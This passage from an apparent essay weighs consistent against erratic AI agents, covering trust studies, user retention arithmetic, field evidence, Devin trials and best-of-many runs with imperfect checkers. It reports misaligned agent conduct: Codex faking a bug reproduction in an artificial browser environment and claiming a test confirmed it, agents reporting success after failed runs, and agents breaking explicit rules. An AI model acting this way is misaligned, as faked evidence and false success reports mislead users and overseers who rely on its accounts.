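In both experiments, people who had seen the aid make easy mistakes trusted it less on the difficult trials and disagreed with it more often. Their performance suffered because they turned down help when they most needed it. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. TAS Library's summary of a 2014 paper by Madhavan similarly reports that screeners were much less likely to trust a system that made errors they would not have made themselves.

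Failure at an easy task is a poor guide to a language model's ability at harder ones, because models have jagged intelligence and can fail at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. Someone who had only seen a 2024 model get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger would have underestimated its mathematical ability. Judging people by such failures is more sensible, since a colleague who can't add up a column of figures probably shouldn't prepare the accounts.

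How much trust Agent A loses may therefore depend on which 20 kinds of task it fails. If people also find those tasks difficult, they will expect some failures and may think no worse of A on the rest. But if A fails at something easy, such as counting the rows in a table, they may stop trusting it even with work it always gets right. B makes mistakes on every kind of task, including the easiest, so its user will regularly see it make mistakes that she would never make. A therefore has the advantage here, unless it fails at tasks people find easy.

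*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two more recent experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which people used a forecast to decide whether to close a school because of expected snow. The forecast was right either 70 or 90 percent of the time and came with or without the raw data behind it. Its errors came from the difficulty of predicting noisy weather in the first experiment and from the algorithm's miscalculations in the second. Short found that the type of error, the success rate and the raw data all affected how people used the forecast. The comparison between error types is weaker than the others because each type was tested in a separate experiment with different participants. The forecast was also a single piece of advice, which people can ignore more easily than work that an agent has already carried out.

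### Can people learn where an agent fails?

The case for A depends on its user learning which tasks it can't do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to test how well people learn an AI system's limits. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept a recommendation from an AI system called Marvin or press a button that always produced the right answer.

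Participants earned four cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. They could not judge the objects on their own, so they could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. At these payoffs, a recommendation was worth accepting only if it was more than 80 percent likely to be right.

In this game, Agent B's user would make $2.00 by accepting all 100 recommendations (90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents). Agent A's user would make $3.20 if she accepted the 80 right recommendations and pressed the button for the rest. If she accepted everything, her gains and losses would cancel out. To beat B's user, she has to foresee more than 62.5 percent of A's failures. This threshold is lower than in most cases of the cost model because, in the game, she loses only four cents when she does a task without the AI.

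#### Simple limits and random ones

Bansal and colleagues varied the rule that decided when Marvin failed. A simple rule might make Marvin wrong about small circles, and a more complicated one might add red squares. They hired 25 workers for each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying.

Workers earned more when one rule described the failures than when it took two. They generally earned less when the objects had more features, which left more possible rules to consider. A's 20 kinds of task would therefore be much easier to learn if they had something in common, such as needing a date calculation, than if they were unrelated.

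One worker, for example, learned only gradually that Marvin failed on small circles, even though the objects had only three features. The worker first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and was slow to see the connection. The worker made most of the wrong decisions before about round 45. An office worker's tasks differ in far more than three ways, and she may not give an agent the same kind twice in a week.

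The researchers then made the failures partly random. In two conditions, Marvin was wrong 85 or 70 percent of the time when the rule applied and always right otherwise. Workers still improved, and nearly all eventually made the best choice. In another condition, Marvin was wrong 85 percent of the time when the rule applied and 15 percent of the time when it didn't. Workers barely improved, and only about half made the best choice even late in the game.

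This is some of the most direct evidence that erratic failures make an AI system harder to use well, but the last condition also gave workers less reason to learn. Accepting a recommendation outside the rule earned an average of one cent when Marvin had a 15 percent chance of error, compared with four cents when Marvin was always right in such cases. Some workers may have understood the rule and decided that an extra cent wasn't worth the risk of losing 16.

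Discarding the lowest-scoring quarter probably also removed some people who tried and failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it is. The game also showed workers after every round whether their decision had been right, but a user gets misleading feedback when an agent reports success after a failed run, as the models tested by Sediqin and colleagues sometimes did.

Researchers have followed up this work less than one might expect. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

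#### Is the most accurate AI the best teammate?

In later work, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to suit their users instead of leaving users to learn a system's limits. They tested this without human participants, by calculating what a perfectly rational user would do if they took the classifier's stated confidence at face value. The gains in expected value did not carry over to delivered value on the real data. They also shrank on most datasets as the penalty for mistakes grew, because a heavier penalty makes the user accept less advice and so leaves the classifier fewer chances to help. On the hospital data, the gain was 0.066 when the penalty for a mistake equaled the reward for a correct decision, 0.008 when it was three times the reward, and zero at five times. On one credit dataset, the gain instead rose from zero to 0.118.

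On another set of credit data, the most accurate linear classifier was right 73 percent of the time, but a user who had it could expect slightly less value (0.487) than one who made every decision alone (0.5). Training for teamwork produced a classifier that was unsure about everything, so the user ignored it. This was better than using the accurate classifier, but only because the user made every decision alone.

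### When an update changes the limits

An update to an agent can invalidate what a user has learned about it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied updates that make an AI system more accurate but conflict with what its users have learned from experience. They measured compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In experiments summarised in *Beyond Accuracy*, a more accurate but incompatible update could make the person and the AI perform worse together.

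The payoffs from Marvin's game show how this can happen. Suppose an update raises A's success rate from 80 to 85 percent by fixing ten kinds of task and breaking five that used to work. A still succeeds on 75 of the old 80 kinds, so the update's compatibility is about 94 percent. A user who hasn't noticed the change still accepts A's work on all 80, so she gets five wrong results and earns $2.20 per hundred tasks instead of $3.20. Once she has learned the new limits she earns $3.40, but she needs 500 tasks at that rate to recover the dollar she lost over 100 tasks while her knowledge was outdated.

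B's user has nothing to relearn after an update. If the update raises B's success rate from 90 to 95 percent, her earnings rise immediately from $2.00 to $3.00 per hundred tasks, no matter which runs it fixes or breaks. A's user benefits as smoothly only if the developer makes sure that everything that worked before still works.

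## Do erratic failures make people stop using agents?

There is good theoretical reason to think that erratic agents lose users they should have kept, but very little direct evidence that real agents do. Abandonment means deciding to stop using an agent, altogether or for one kind of task. A user can lose trust in an agent without abandoning it, because doing the work herself would be worse.

### The hot stove effect

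Someone who stops using an agent after a bad experience also stops learning about it, so she never finds out if she was merely unlucky. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They used it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change, when perhaps they simply drop things that went badly at first.

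Suppose many people try the erratic agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on every kind of task. Each person gives it two tasks. If both runs succeed, she gives it ten more, and if either fails, she stops.

| First two runs | Share of users | Further runs | Average success rate these users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 64% | 10 | 83% |
| One fails | 32% | None | 50% |
| Both fail | 4% | None | 0% |

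Averaged over all users, the agent appears to succeed 69 percent of the time, 11 points below its actual rate. The lucky users began with a perfect record, and ten more runs brought their impression close to the truth, but the unlucky users never had their impression corrected.

Agent A also succeeds 80 percent of the time on average, but this bias doesn't affect it if each user repeats one kind of task. Eighty percent of its users see only successes and 20 percent see only failures, so their average impression is exactly 80 percent. Users who leave are right to do so, because A would have kept failing at their task. Under the same rule, Agent B appears to succeed 83 percent of the time instead of 90. The hot stove effect therefore removes most of B's lead over A but doesn't reverse it.

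The bias can appear even when users don't leave. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the average impression is too low whenever people take a larger sample after a better start. If the unlucky users in the example gave the agent one more task before stopping, it would appear to succeed 74 percent of the time, which is still too low.

The bias also grows with variability. In Denrell's example, an option pays zero on average. People try it twice, then ten more times if the first results were positive or once more if they weren't. Their final estimates average −0.14 when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.71 when it is 5. The bias fades as people collect more results. Perfectly rational learners, who allow for how little they have seen, are right on average, but in Denrell's model most of them still end up with too low an estimate.

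Denrell says experiments on individuals support the effect well, and that psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Reading reviews may not help much, because they can have the same problem. If people avoid products with bad reviews, few will try those products and write more favorable ones.

### How many users would stay?

Suppose each user tries an agent up to 30 times and leaves at her second failure. Suppose also that she always brings the same kind of task, like a bookkeeper who uses an agent only to match invoices with payments. With Agent A, the 20 percent of users whose task it can't do leave after two runs, and the other 80 percent never see a failure. With Agent B, a user stays only if she sees one failure or none:

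0.9^30 + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9^29 ≈ 0.18

So A keeps 80 percent of its users and B keeps 18 percent, although B has the higher success rate.

The result changes if each user brings a random mix of all 100 kinds of task. Every run with A then has a 20 percent chance of failing, and by the same calculation A keeps about 1 percent of its users. B still keeps 18 percent because its chance of success is the same for every task. A's consistency doesn't help users who can't predict which tasks it will fail at and rarely bring the same task twice.

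Most people are probably somewhere in between. If a user rotates among five kinds of task, she stays with A only if it can do all five, since she will soon need any it can't do again. In that case, 32 percent of A's users stay. But if she stops bringing A a kind of task once it has failed at it, she leaves only when A can't do two or more of the five, and 74 percent stay. Giving up on an agent for one kind of task can therefore make a user more likely to keep using it for others.

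A also retains more users when they know its limits in advance, even if tasks arrive in a random mix. If users hold back the tasks they expect A to fail and still give it 30 others, A retains more users than B once they can foresee about 56 percent of its failures. If they can foresee 90 percent, A retains 83 percent of its users. The 56 percent threshold is easier to meet than most of those in the cost model, because here a failure the user doesn't foresee only uses up some of their patience.

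All these figures also assume that people leave at the second failure. A user who follows that rule could reject an agent that had succeeded in 28 of 30 runs. The table compares this rule with two more forgiving ones.

| When the user leaves | A, one kind of task | A, random mix | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the second failure | 80% | 1% | 18% |
| After two failures in a row | 80% | 36% | 77% |
| At the seventh failure | 80% | 61% | 97% |

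If users leave only after two failures in a row, A's advantage nearly disappears, even when they always bring the same kind of task. If they put up with six failures, B keeps more of them than A. For users with one kind of task, the advantage passes from A to B between the fourth failure and the fifth. Nobody seems to have measured which rule users follow, and it presumably varies with the damage a failure does, since people might forgive six clumsy summaries but not two wrong payments.

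Retention also depends on whether users notice the failures. If B's users notice only half of its failures and leave at the second one they see, B keeps 55 percent of them instead of 18. A developer could therefore keep more users by making failures harder to spot, so a high retention rate doesn't prove that an agent serves its users well.

### What happened when a film service was erratic

The closest field evidence on whether variable quality makes customers leave comes from a video-on-demand service that a company tested in three American cities in 2003 and 2004. Subscribers paid $7.99 a month for a box holding 100 films, and the company could broadcast up to 40 new ones to it each month. How many arrived depended on the signal, which varied with the household's location and the weather. In *Service Quality Variability and Termination Behavior*, Sriram, Chintagunta and Manchanda (2012)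 studied 3,246 subscribing households, 695 of which left during the period.

The data suit the question unusually well because the box recorded the signal each household received, and households had little control over it. The results therefore don't simply reflect fussier customers choosing a better service. Sriram and colleagues say research on this is scarce largely because companies can rarely link what customers experienced to whether they stayed.

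Among households with above-median variability, 24.7 percent left, compared with 19.9 percent of the rest. Average quality mattered much more. Of the households with a below-median average signal, 32.7 percent left, compared with 11.9 percent of those above the median.

The effect of variability went in opposite directions for good and bad service:

| Average quality | Left, steady service | Left, variable service |
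|---|---|---|
| High | 10.5% | 15.4% |
| Low | 42.9% | 28.5% |

Sriram and colleagues explain this with two competing effects. Households disliked variability, which encouraged them to leave, but it also made it harder for them to judge the quality of their service. The company had advertised the maximum number of new films, so most subscribers probably expected more than they got. Those with steadily poor reception soon realised they had expected too much, while those with variable reception could keep hoping that the next month would be better.

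Sriram and colleagues also grouped households with nearly equal average quality. In this closer comparison, variability in good service looks less harmful. In four of the groups with above-median quality, variable service raised the share of households that left by zero to four percentage points. A fifth group had a gap of 15 points, but only 17 of its households had variable service. In most of the groups with poor service, variability lowered the share that left by more than 20 points.

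These results only partly support the retention example. At the rates in the table, a steady service that is good for 80 percent of users and bad for 20 percent, like Agent A with one kind of task per user, would lose about 17 percent of its users (0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 42.9). A variable service with a high average, like Agent B, would lose 15.4 percent. The comparison is crude because "high" and "low" only mean above and below the median. The gap between A and B was much larger in the example because it used a very strict rule for when users leave, and the film subscribers were more patient than that.

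The share of households that left rose with the number of months of poor signal but hardly fell with the number of good months. Sriram and colleagues also ruled out the idea that a few very good months had kept households with poor, variable service from leaving, an idea they trace to an earlier study of business contracts, *The Effect of Service Experiences over Time on a Supplier's Retention*.

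The published version of *Service Quality Variability and Termination Behavior*, from 2015, adds an estimate that raising average quality by 1 percent reduced departures by 1.1 percent among households with steady service, but by only 0.41 percent among those with variable service. If users of agents behave similarly, improving an agent's success rate will do less to keep users if the agent is erratic than if it is consistent.

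Another field study, *Assessing the Effects of Service Variability on Consumer Confidence and Behavior*, followed more than 12,000 experiences of 3,084 consumers over two years. Small variations in quality greatly reduced their confidence, and further variation had less effect. If the same is true of agents, making a very erratic agent slightly steadier might barely change what people think of it.

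Subscribers to a film service could see at once how many new films had arrived, but an agent's user may not notice a failure for weeks. That delay probably makes people slower to leave an erratic agent than an erratic film service. However, an agent's user may lose a customer because of a failure, while film subscribers lost little more than some entertainment in a bad month, and this difference probably makes people quicker to leave the agent.

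### What users say about unreliable AI

The available evidence on whether erratic failures make people stop using agents is indirect, because no known public dataset links the failures a user experienced from run to run with that user's decision to stop. Such a dataset would have to record what each user asked for, which runs failed, whether the user noticed, and when they stopped using the agent. Benchmarks record failures but don't involve real users, and companies' usage figures don't show what went wrong for the users they count. Developers have logs of their users' activity but may not know which runs failed, especially when the agent reported success.

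The largest source is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with 80,508 users of its chatbot Claude in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and software sorted the answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised in 26.7 percent of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent. People named 2.3 concerns on average, and unreliability wasn't the main one for many people.

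In a separate count, 37 percent of people said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and about four-fifths of them had seen this happen. One American complained of the "permanent 'fact-check tax'" created by an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong.

But Anthropic invited people with Claude accounts to take part in this study, and acknowledges that they were active users who had found enough value to continue. Anyone who had given up on AI after a few bad results was unlikely to be among them. The interviewer also asked how AI might develop in ways that conflicted with people's values, not what would make them stop using it.

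Some answers suggest that people can tolerate a lot of unreliability and often keep using agents after they fail. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of real benefit to their decisions. They may be good at catching errors, or the help may be valuable enough to justify the checking.

An older survey of businesses has the same weakness. *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) describes a March 2025 survey by the research company CB Insights of more than 40 customers of AI agents. Nearly half cited reliability as a problem, making it the most common complaint. But customers also complained about security and about connecting agents to their existing software, and either problem could lead a customer to end a contract for a perfectly consistent agent.

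In a more recent survey, from October 2026, the market research company Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults, who may never have tried an agent, about personal AI agents. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26 percent would consider using one, 51 percent would not and the rest were unsure. Half wouldn't let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking first. In a parallel American survey, 32 percent would consider using an agent and 40 percent wouldn't let one do any of the tasks without checking first.

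The Australians were more willing to delegate where a mistake would do little harm. A quarter would let an agent add items to a shopping list unsupervised, but only 8 percent would let it book flights or holidays and 7 percent would let it make a purchase. This fits the idea that people care how much harm a failure would do, but they could equally want to control their own money, even if the agent were flawless. Willingness also varied widely with age, as 38 percent of people under 30 would consider an agent, compared with 12 percent of those over 55. Experience of erratic failures is unlikely to explain that gap.

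### Why did people stop using ChatGPT Agent?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 to carry out computer tasks for paying subscribers, such as buying the ingredients for a dinner party. Around the launch, four million subscribers, about 11 percent of the total, used it in a week. A few months later the number had fallen below one million, according to a person with knowledge of the product whom Palazzolo and Muppidi cite in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* (The Information).

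People clearly tried ChatGPT Agent and left, but the source for the report gave a reason other than erratic failures. People didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a web browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know the product existed, and that problems with speed, reliability and security didn't help. Many early users were probably also just curious and would have tried any new feature once.

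Users may not know what an agent is for partly because it is unreliable. If they can't tell which tasks will succeed, they have trouble finding a regular use for it, so they never come to repeat one task and benefit from consistency. But people may also have no use for an agent that never fails. The weekly totals can't distinguish these cases or show how many individuals left, since new users may have replaced some of them.

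OpenAI's other agents have done much better. By July 2026, its coding agent Codex and a newer product, ChatGPT Work, had about 10 million weekly users combined, according to a company estimate reported by The Next Web (2026). Codex alone had grown from 5 million weekly users at the end of May to roughly 8 million by mid-July. These totals aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT Agent's, which counted only paying users. Still, the growth rules out any general claim that people try agents and then give up on them. Coding agents have an obvious purpose, and even an erratic one can be worth keeping if automatic tests catch its mistakes.

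### Ordering food and booking rides

Consumer agents that run errands have had a slower start. In calls with financial analysts in October and November 2026, executives from three large services said outside agents brought in almost no business. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million in total. DoorDash had received "maybe several hundred orders" from agents since they began operating. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number coming from agents "very non-material".

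These figures show that few people have started using the agents, but they don't measure how many gave up. Two of the main agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had launched only in September.

An agent also can't save much time on ordering a ride or food. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said a typical customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. If an agent succeeded 90 percent of the time and the customer ordered the failed rides herself, it would save time only if she could write the request and check the result in less than 45 seconds. Perfect reliability would raise that limit by just five seconds, so no one would notice Agent A's advantage here.

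Travel takes longer to plan, but Chesky said 80 percent of travellers like researching their trips. For them, an agent that did all the research perfectly would take away part of the fun. Trust matters too, and not only in the agent's competence. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, a customer-service software company, told Osmonbekov that shoppers want to know how an agent will use their credit card details before they hand them over.

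IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a Business Insider report, mentions that mistakes in orders put some consumers off shopping agents, but gives no figures. The three companies' explanations also deserve some caution, because all three are building AI tools for their own apps and would presumably prefer customers to order there.

### A month with Devin

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, provide the account that best fits the claim about erratic failures. Their small team of programmers at the research company Answer.AI tried Devin, an agent that its developer promoted as a fully autonomous software engineer, on 20 real tasks. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive.

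Devin's first two tasks went well. It copied data from one application to another and built a tool for tracking planets, which encouraged the team to give it more work. It then failed at tasks that looked similar or easier. It spent over a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support, inventing features that didn't exist. The team couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, and this worried them more than the failures themselves. They went back to tools such as Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, in which the programmer directs each step.

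This is the reverse of the hot stove effect. Two early successes led the team to overestimate Devin, and they discovered their mistake because they kept using it. If the first two tasks had been among the 14 failures, the team might have stopped there with a roughly accurate opinion based on only two tasks.

The team had several other reasons to stop using Devin, however. With three successes in 20 tasks, it would have been hard to justify even if they could have predicted every failure. It often took days over tasks that should have taken hours. Failed attempts also wasted a lot of the team's time. One programmer spent several hours trying to rescue a feature before giving up and writing it by hand in about 90 minutes.

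Whitaker could predict Devin's failures to some extent, but he still had no use for it. He wrote that Devin could do small, well-defined tasks, which he could do faster himself, and that he expected it to fail at the larger ones that might have saved him time. An agent like A is worth keeping only if the tasks it always succeeds at are ones its user wants to hand over.

Another programmer had similar early results but kept using Devin. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024) describes giving it ten tasks at the AI company Liquid AI in December 2024, using $212 in credits. Devin completed one task fully and one partly. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) was still a subscriber and called the $500 a month a good investment, having also begun paying for Devin to work on personal projects.

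Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and sometimes at ones that seemed routine. But it was always available, and tuliren compared it to giving each engineer three to five interns and having the engineer finish their work. For someone with a long list of projects that nobody else would ever start, a failed run was little worse than leaving the project undone. Answer.AI's programmers were comparing Devin with doing the work themselves, so the same kind of failure was a good reason to stop using it.

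## When is an occasionally brilliant agent the better choice?

An agent that fails most of the time, as Devin did in tuliren's first test, can be more useful than a reliable one if failed runs waste little time or money and the user can tell when a run has succeeded.

### Keeping the best of many runs

Suppose a steady agent can never solve a certain hard problem, while an erratic one solves it in 10 percent of runs. By the pass@k formula, the erratic agent has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent runs (1 − 0.9^20). If answers are easy to check and failed runs do no damage, the user can throw away the failures and keep the solution.

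If an agent solves a user's problem in one run out of ten, she needs ten runs on average for each solution, so a solution has to be worth more to her than ten runs and ten checks. If she could do the task herself in 30 minutes and has to check each answer by hand, the agent saves her time only if a check takes less than 3 minutes. But if she couldn't solve the problem at all, she might be willing to spend weeks checking.

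A user can also combine the two agents. Agent A's user knows which 20 kinds of task it fails, so she can give those to the erratic agent. If she allows up to 20 runs for each, the two agents together finish about 98 of her 100 tasks, and she only has to check the results for those 20.

The programmer Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, uses a hypothetical example to show how much the task matters. An AI that solved an open problem in mathematics once in every 100 attempts and wrote gibberish the other 99 times would be a great success, but one that did a reasonable code review once in 100 attempts would be useless. This is probably because mathematicians can often recognise a correct proof they couldn't have found themselves, while users may have to review the code to tell whether a code review is good.

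The arithmetic also assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If the agent solves the same one in ten hard problems every time and never solves the others, running it 20 times solves no more than running it once. Luu notes that on most tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the best models either pass all four runs or fail nearly all of them. Repeated runs may therefore help with fewer tasks than the average success rate suggests.

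### When the checker makes mistakes

Few checks are perfect. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones. If the erratic agent gives 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones in 100 runs, the check accepts all 10 right answers and an average of 4.5 wrong ones, so only about 69 percent of the accepted answers are right.

With the weaker checker, a user who stops at the first accepted answer and gives up after 20 runs gets a right answer 66 percent of the time, a wrong one 30 percent of the time (a silent failure) and nothing 4 percent of the time. With a perfect checker, she would get a right answer 88 percent of the time and nothing the other 12 percent. Allowing more runs hardly helps, because the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 69 percent.

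In general, if the agent succeeds with probability p and the checker accepts a share e of wrong answers,

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × e)

The rarer the success, the stricter the checker has to be.

| Success rate per run | Runs for a 90% chance of one success | Accepted answers that are right, if e is 5% | Accepted answers that are right, if e is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
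| 50% | 4 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 22 | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 230 | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2% | 50% |

A user who wants 95 percent of accepted answers to be right needs a checker that accepts less than about 0.6 percent of wrong answers if the agent succeeds once in ten runs, or about 0.05 percent if it succeeds once in 100. Adding a second check can be an easy way to reach that target. If each check accepts 5 percent of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25 percent of wrong answers pass both. For the agent that succeeds once in ten runs, 98 percent of accepted answers are then right. The second check doesn't help if it accepts the same wrong answers as the first.

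### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics now has checks that are close to perfect. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published the proof not as a conventional paper but in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written.

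Mathematicians had confirmed the proof by the next afternoon, though no one could have read it all in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts had already vetted that statement. Several independently written programs then accepted every step, and two of them have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that any malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere.

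The checks were quick as well as strict. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the full proof in about 28 minutes. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival proof of more than 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and considered far from ready.

With a checker like this, users don't need to predict which attempts will succeed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a forecast in which Claude gave such an effort about a 0.05 percent chance of working within 40 days. The forecast was terrible, but it didn't harm the proof.

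The proof depended on Alpöge's expertise, so it was not a lucky result from thousands of attempts. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes choosing two ideas to combine and guiding Claude to the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A less expert user might have run the same model many times without making progress.

OpenAI's solution to another famous problem is closer to a brute search. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), the search took 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of agent time, which few problems would justify. The agents may have built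 on each other's work, so this isn't a clear example of independent runs either.

A user who needs to understand an answer has to do much more than check it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the Lean proof with his own checks by November 21. A day later, his draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

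Mathematics is also unusual because people can easily state what they want. The Lean volunteers had to check that the proof was of the right theorem, but number theorists had agreed on its wording long before. In most other work, deciding exactly what counts as a right answer is a large part of the job.

### Many erratic agents and good tests

Software is the most important everyday case, because tests can catch many mistakes automatically. In 2025 Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. It named several changes that were obviously wrong, then a plausible one, and reported that a test had confirmed it. He asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. The experience would have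 put most people off, but Luu began using agents heavily after it.

The calculation for the 5 percent checker assumed that wrong answers pass at a fixed rate, but Codex's wrong answers became more convincing as Luu asked for more evidence. A user who keeps rejecting an agent's answers may end up accepting the one that best fools her. The check that worked was one the agent couldn't influence.

Luu's trust in testing comes from his years at Centaur, a small processor designer. It had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers, and about 1,000 machines constantly running tests, most of which were new and randomly generated. Its engineers didn't review each other's code by default, yet the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu argues that the same approach suits agents, which write far more code than anyone can review. He warns that when agents make hundreds of changes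 a day, anything the tests don't cover gets worse quickly. Agents are also bad at designing these tests without direction, so a person still has to find the gaps.

Easy checks made a large difference to his results. When he asked agents to explain when a bug had been introduced, they were wrong about half the time, even after several independent rounds of analysis. Making them test their explanations by running code removed most of the wrong ones. For reports of new bugs, he had separate agents try to confirm each one. Giving them different roles, including some whose job was to disagree, worked better than repeating the same question. This fits the arithmetic, since a second check is useful only if its errors differ from the first check's.

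In Luu's experience, these checks mattered at least as much as the model. His acquaintance Dennis Snell spent a day separating real problems from a lot of nonsense in security reports that Anthropic had produced with its Mythos model. Luu used a model he thought somewhat less capable, and his process produced a steady stream of real bugs with no known false alarms.

Luu even finds uses for output he knows will be wrong. For one data analysis, he let agents work in a loop for a few days and corrected them occasionally. Every uncorrected part he checked contained mistakes. Still, he got an acceptable result with about five minutes of his own time. He estimates that it would have taken him one to three hours if he had steered the agent closely, and about two days without AI. These figures are one programmer's guesses, and they depend on his skill at spotting bad analysis. He thinks agents help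 experts more than beginners.

His measurements of agents that make programs run faster show how much a user can gain by keeping the best run. On one task, a GPT-5.5 agent achieved an average speedup of 1 percent over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. The average results of the best and worst GPT setups he tested differed by only 6.9 points, so luck in a single run mattered more than the choice of model. If the agent's results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs would average a speedup of about 13 percent. Ten runs would cost about $240, which is a lot for a program that someone uses once a month but very little for one that keeps a data centre busy.

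More runs also produce more failures, which add up when nobody can discard them. Luu estimates that his agents broke an explicit instruction about once per 100 "rule-agent-days". A rule-agent-day is one agent working under one rule for one day. Ten agents with ten rules would therefore break about one rule a day, which a person reviewing the work will usually catch. With 1,000 agents and the same ten rules, it would be about 100 a day. If the agents ship their changes without review and a broken rule can do serious damage, the user needs a more reliable agent or better guardrails.

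### When sameness is a defect

People who ask for an illustration, a slogan or a plot usually want several options to choose from. If an agent returns the same competent draft every time, they get only one idea however often they ask.

Suppose a user scores drafts from 0 to 100, and each agent's scores follow a bell curve. The steady agent's drafts average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and the erratic agent's average 60 with a standard deviation of 15. If she wants one draft, the steady agent is ten points better on average. If she keeps the best of four drafts, that draft averages about 75 with either agent. With ten drafts, the best from the erratic agent averages 83 and the best from the steady agent 78.

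She has to look at all ten, which takes seconds for pictures and perhaps a few minutes for slogans. For novels it would take weeks, and she might then prefer the steady agent. If the draft is only for her, her own taste decides whether it is good, so she can't accept a wrong answer as someone relying on a weak test might.

### Work that takes an expert to judge

Research and strategy also reward originality, but in these fields a bad idea can look much like a good one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. Their project CRUX tests agents on long, messy tasks. In its first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by leading agents.

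Running those agents more often might eventually produce a good paper, but someone would have to find it. If one paper in 20 were good and each took a day to review, an expert would spend about 20 days reviewing to find each good one, and she might do better to write one herself.

METR's November 2026 update found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that an AI reviewer couldn't yet replace the expert on work like this.

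Easy checking also helps developers build brilliant agents. Much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. This is easier when software can check whether the model succeeded. Agents therefore tend to produce their best results in the kinds of work where users can identify them. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

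Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that people make too much of this gap, because AI is improving quickly at nearly everything, tasks are verifiable to different degrees, and models are only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-verify ones. He may well be right about the models, but strategies don't become easier to check when an agent gets better at devising them. If one plan in ten were brilliant, a manager might have to carry out all ten to find it.

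### Do people prefer brilliance?

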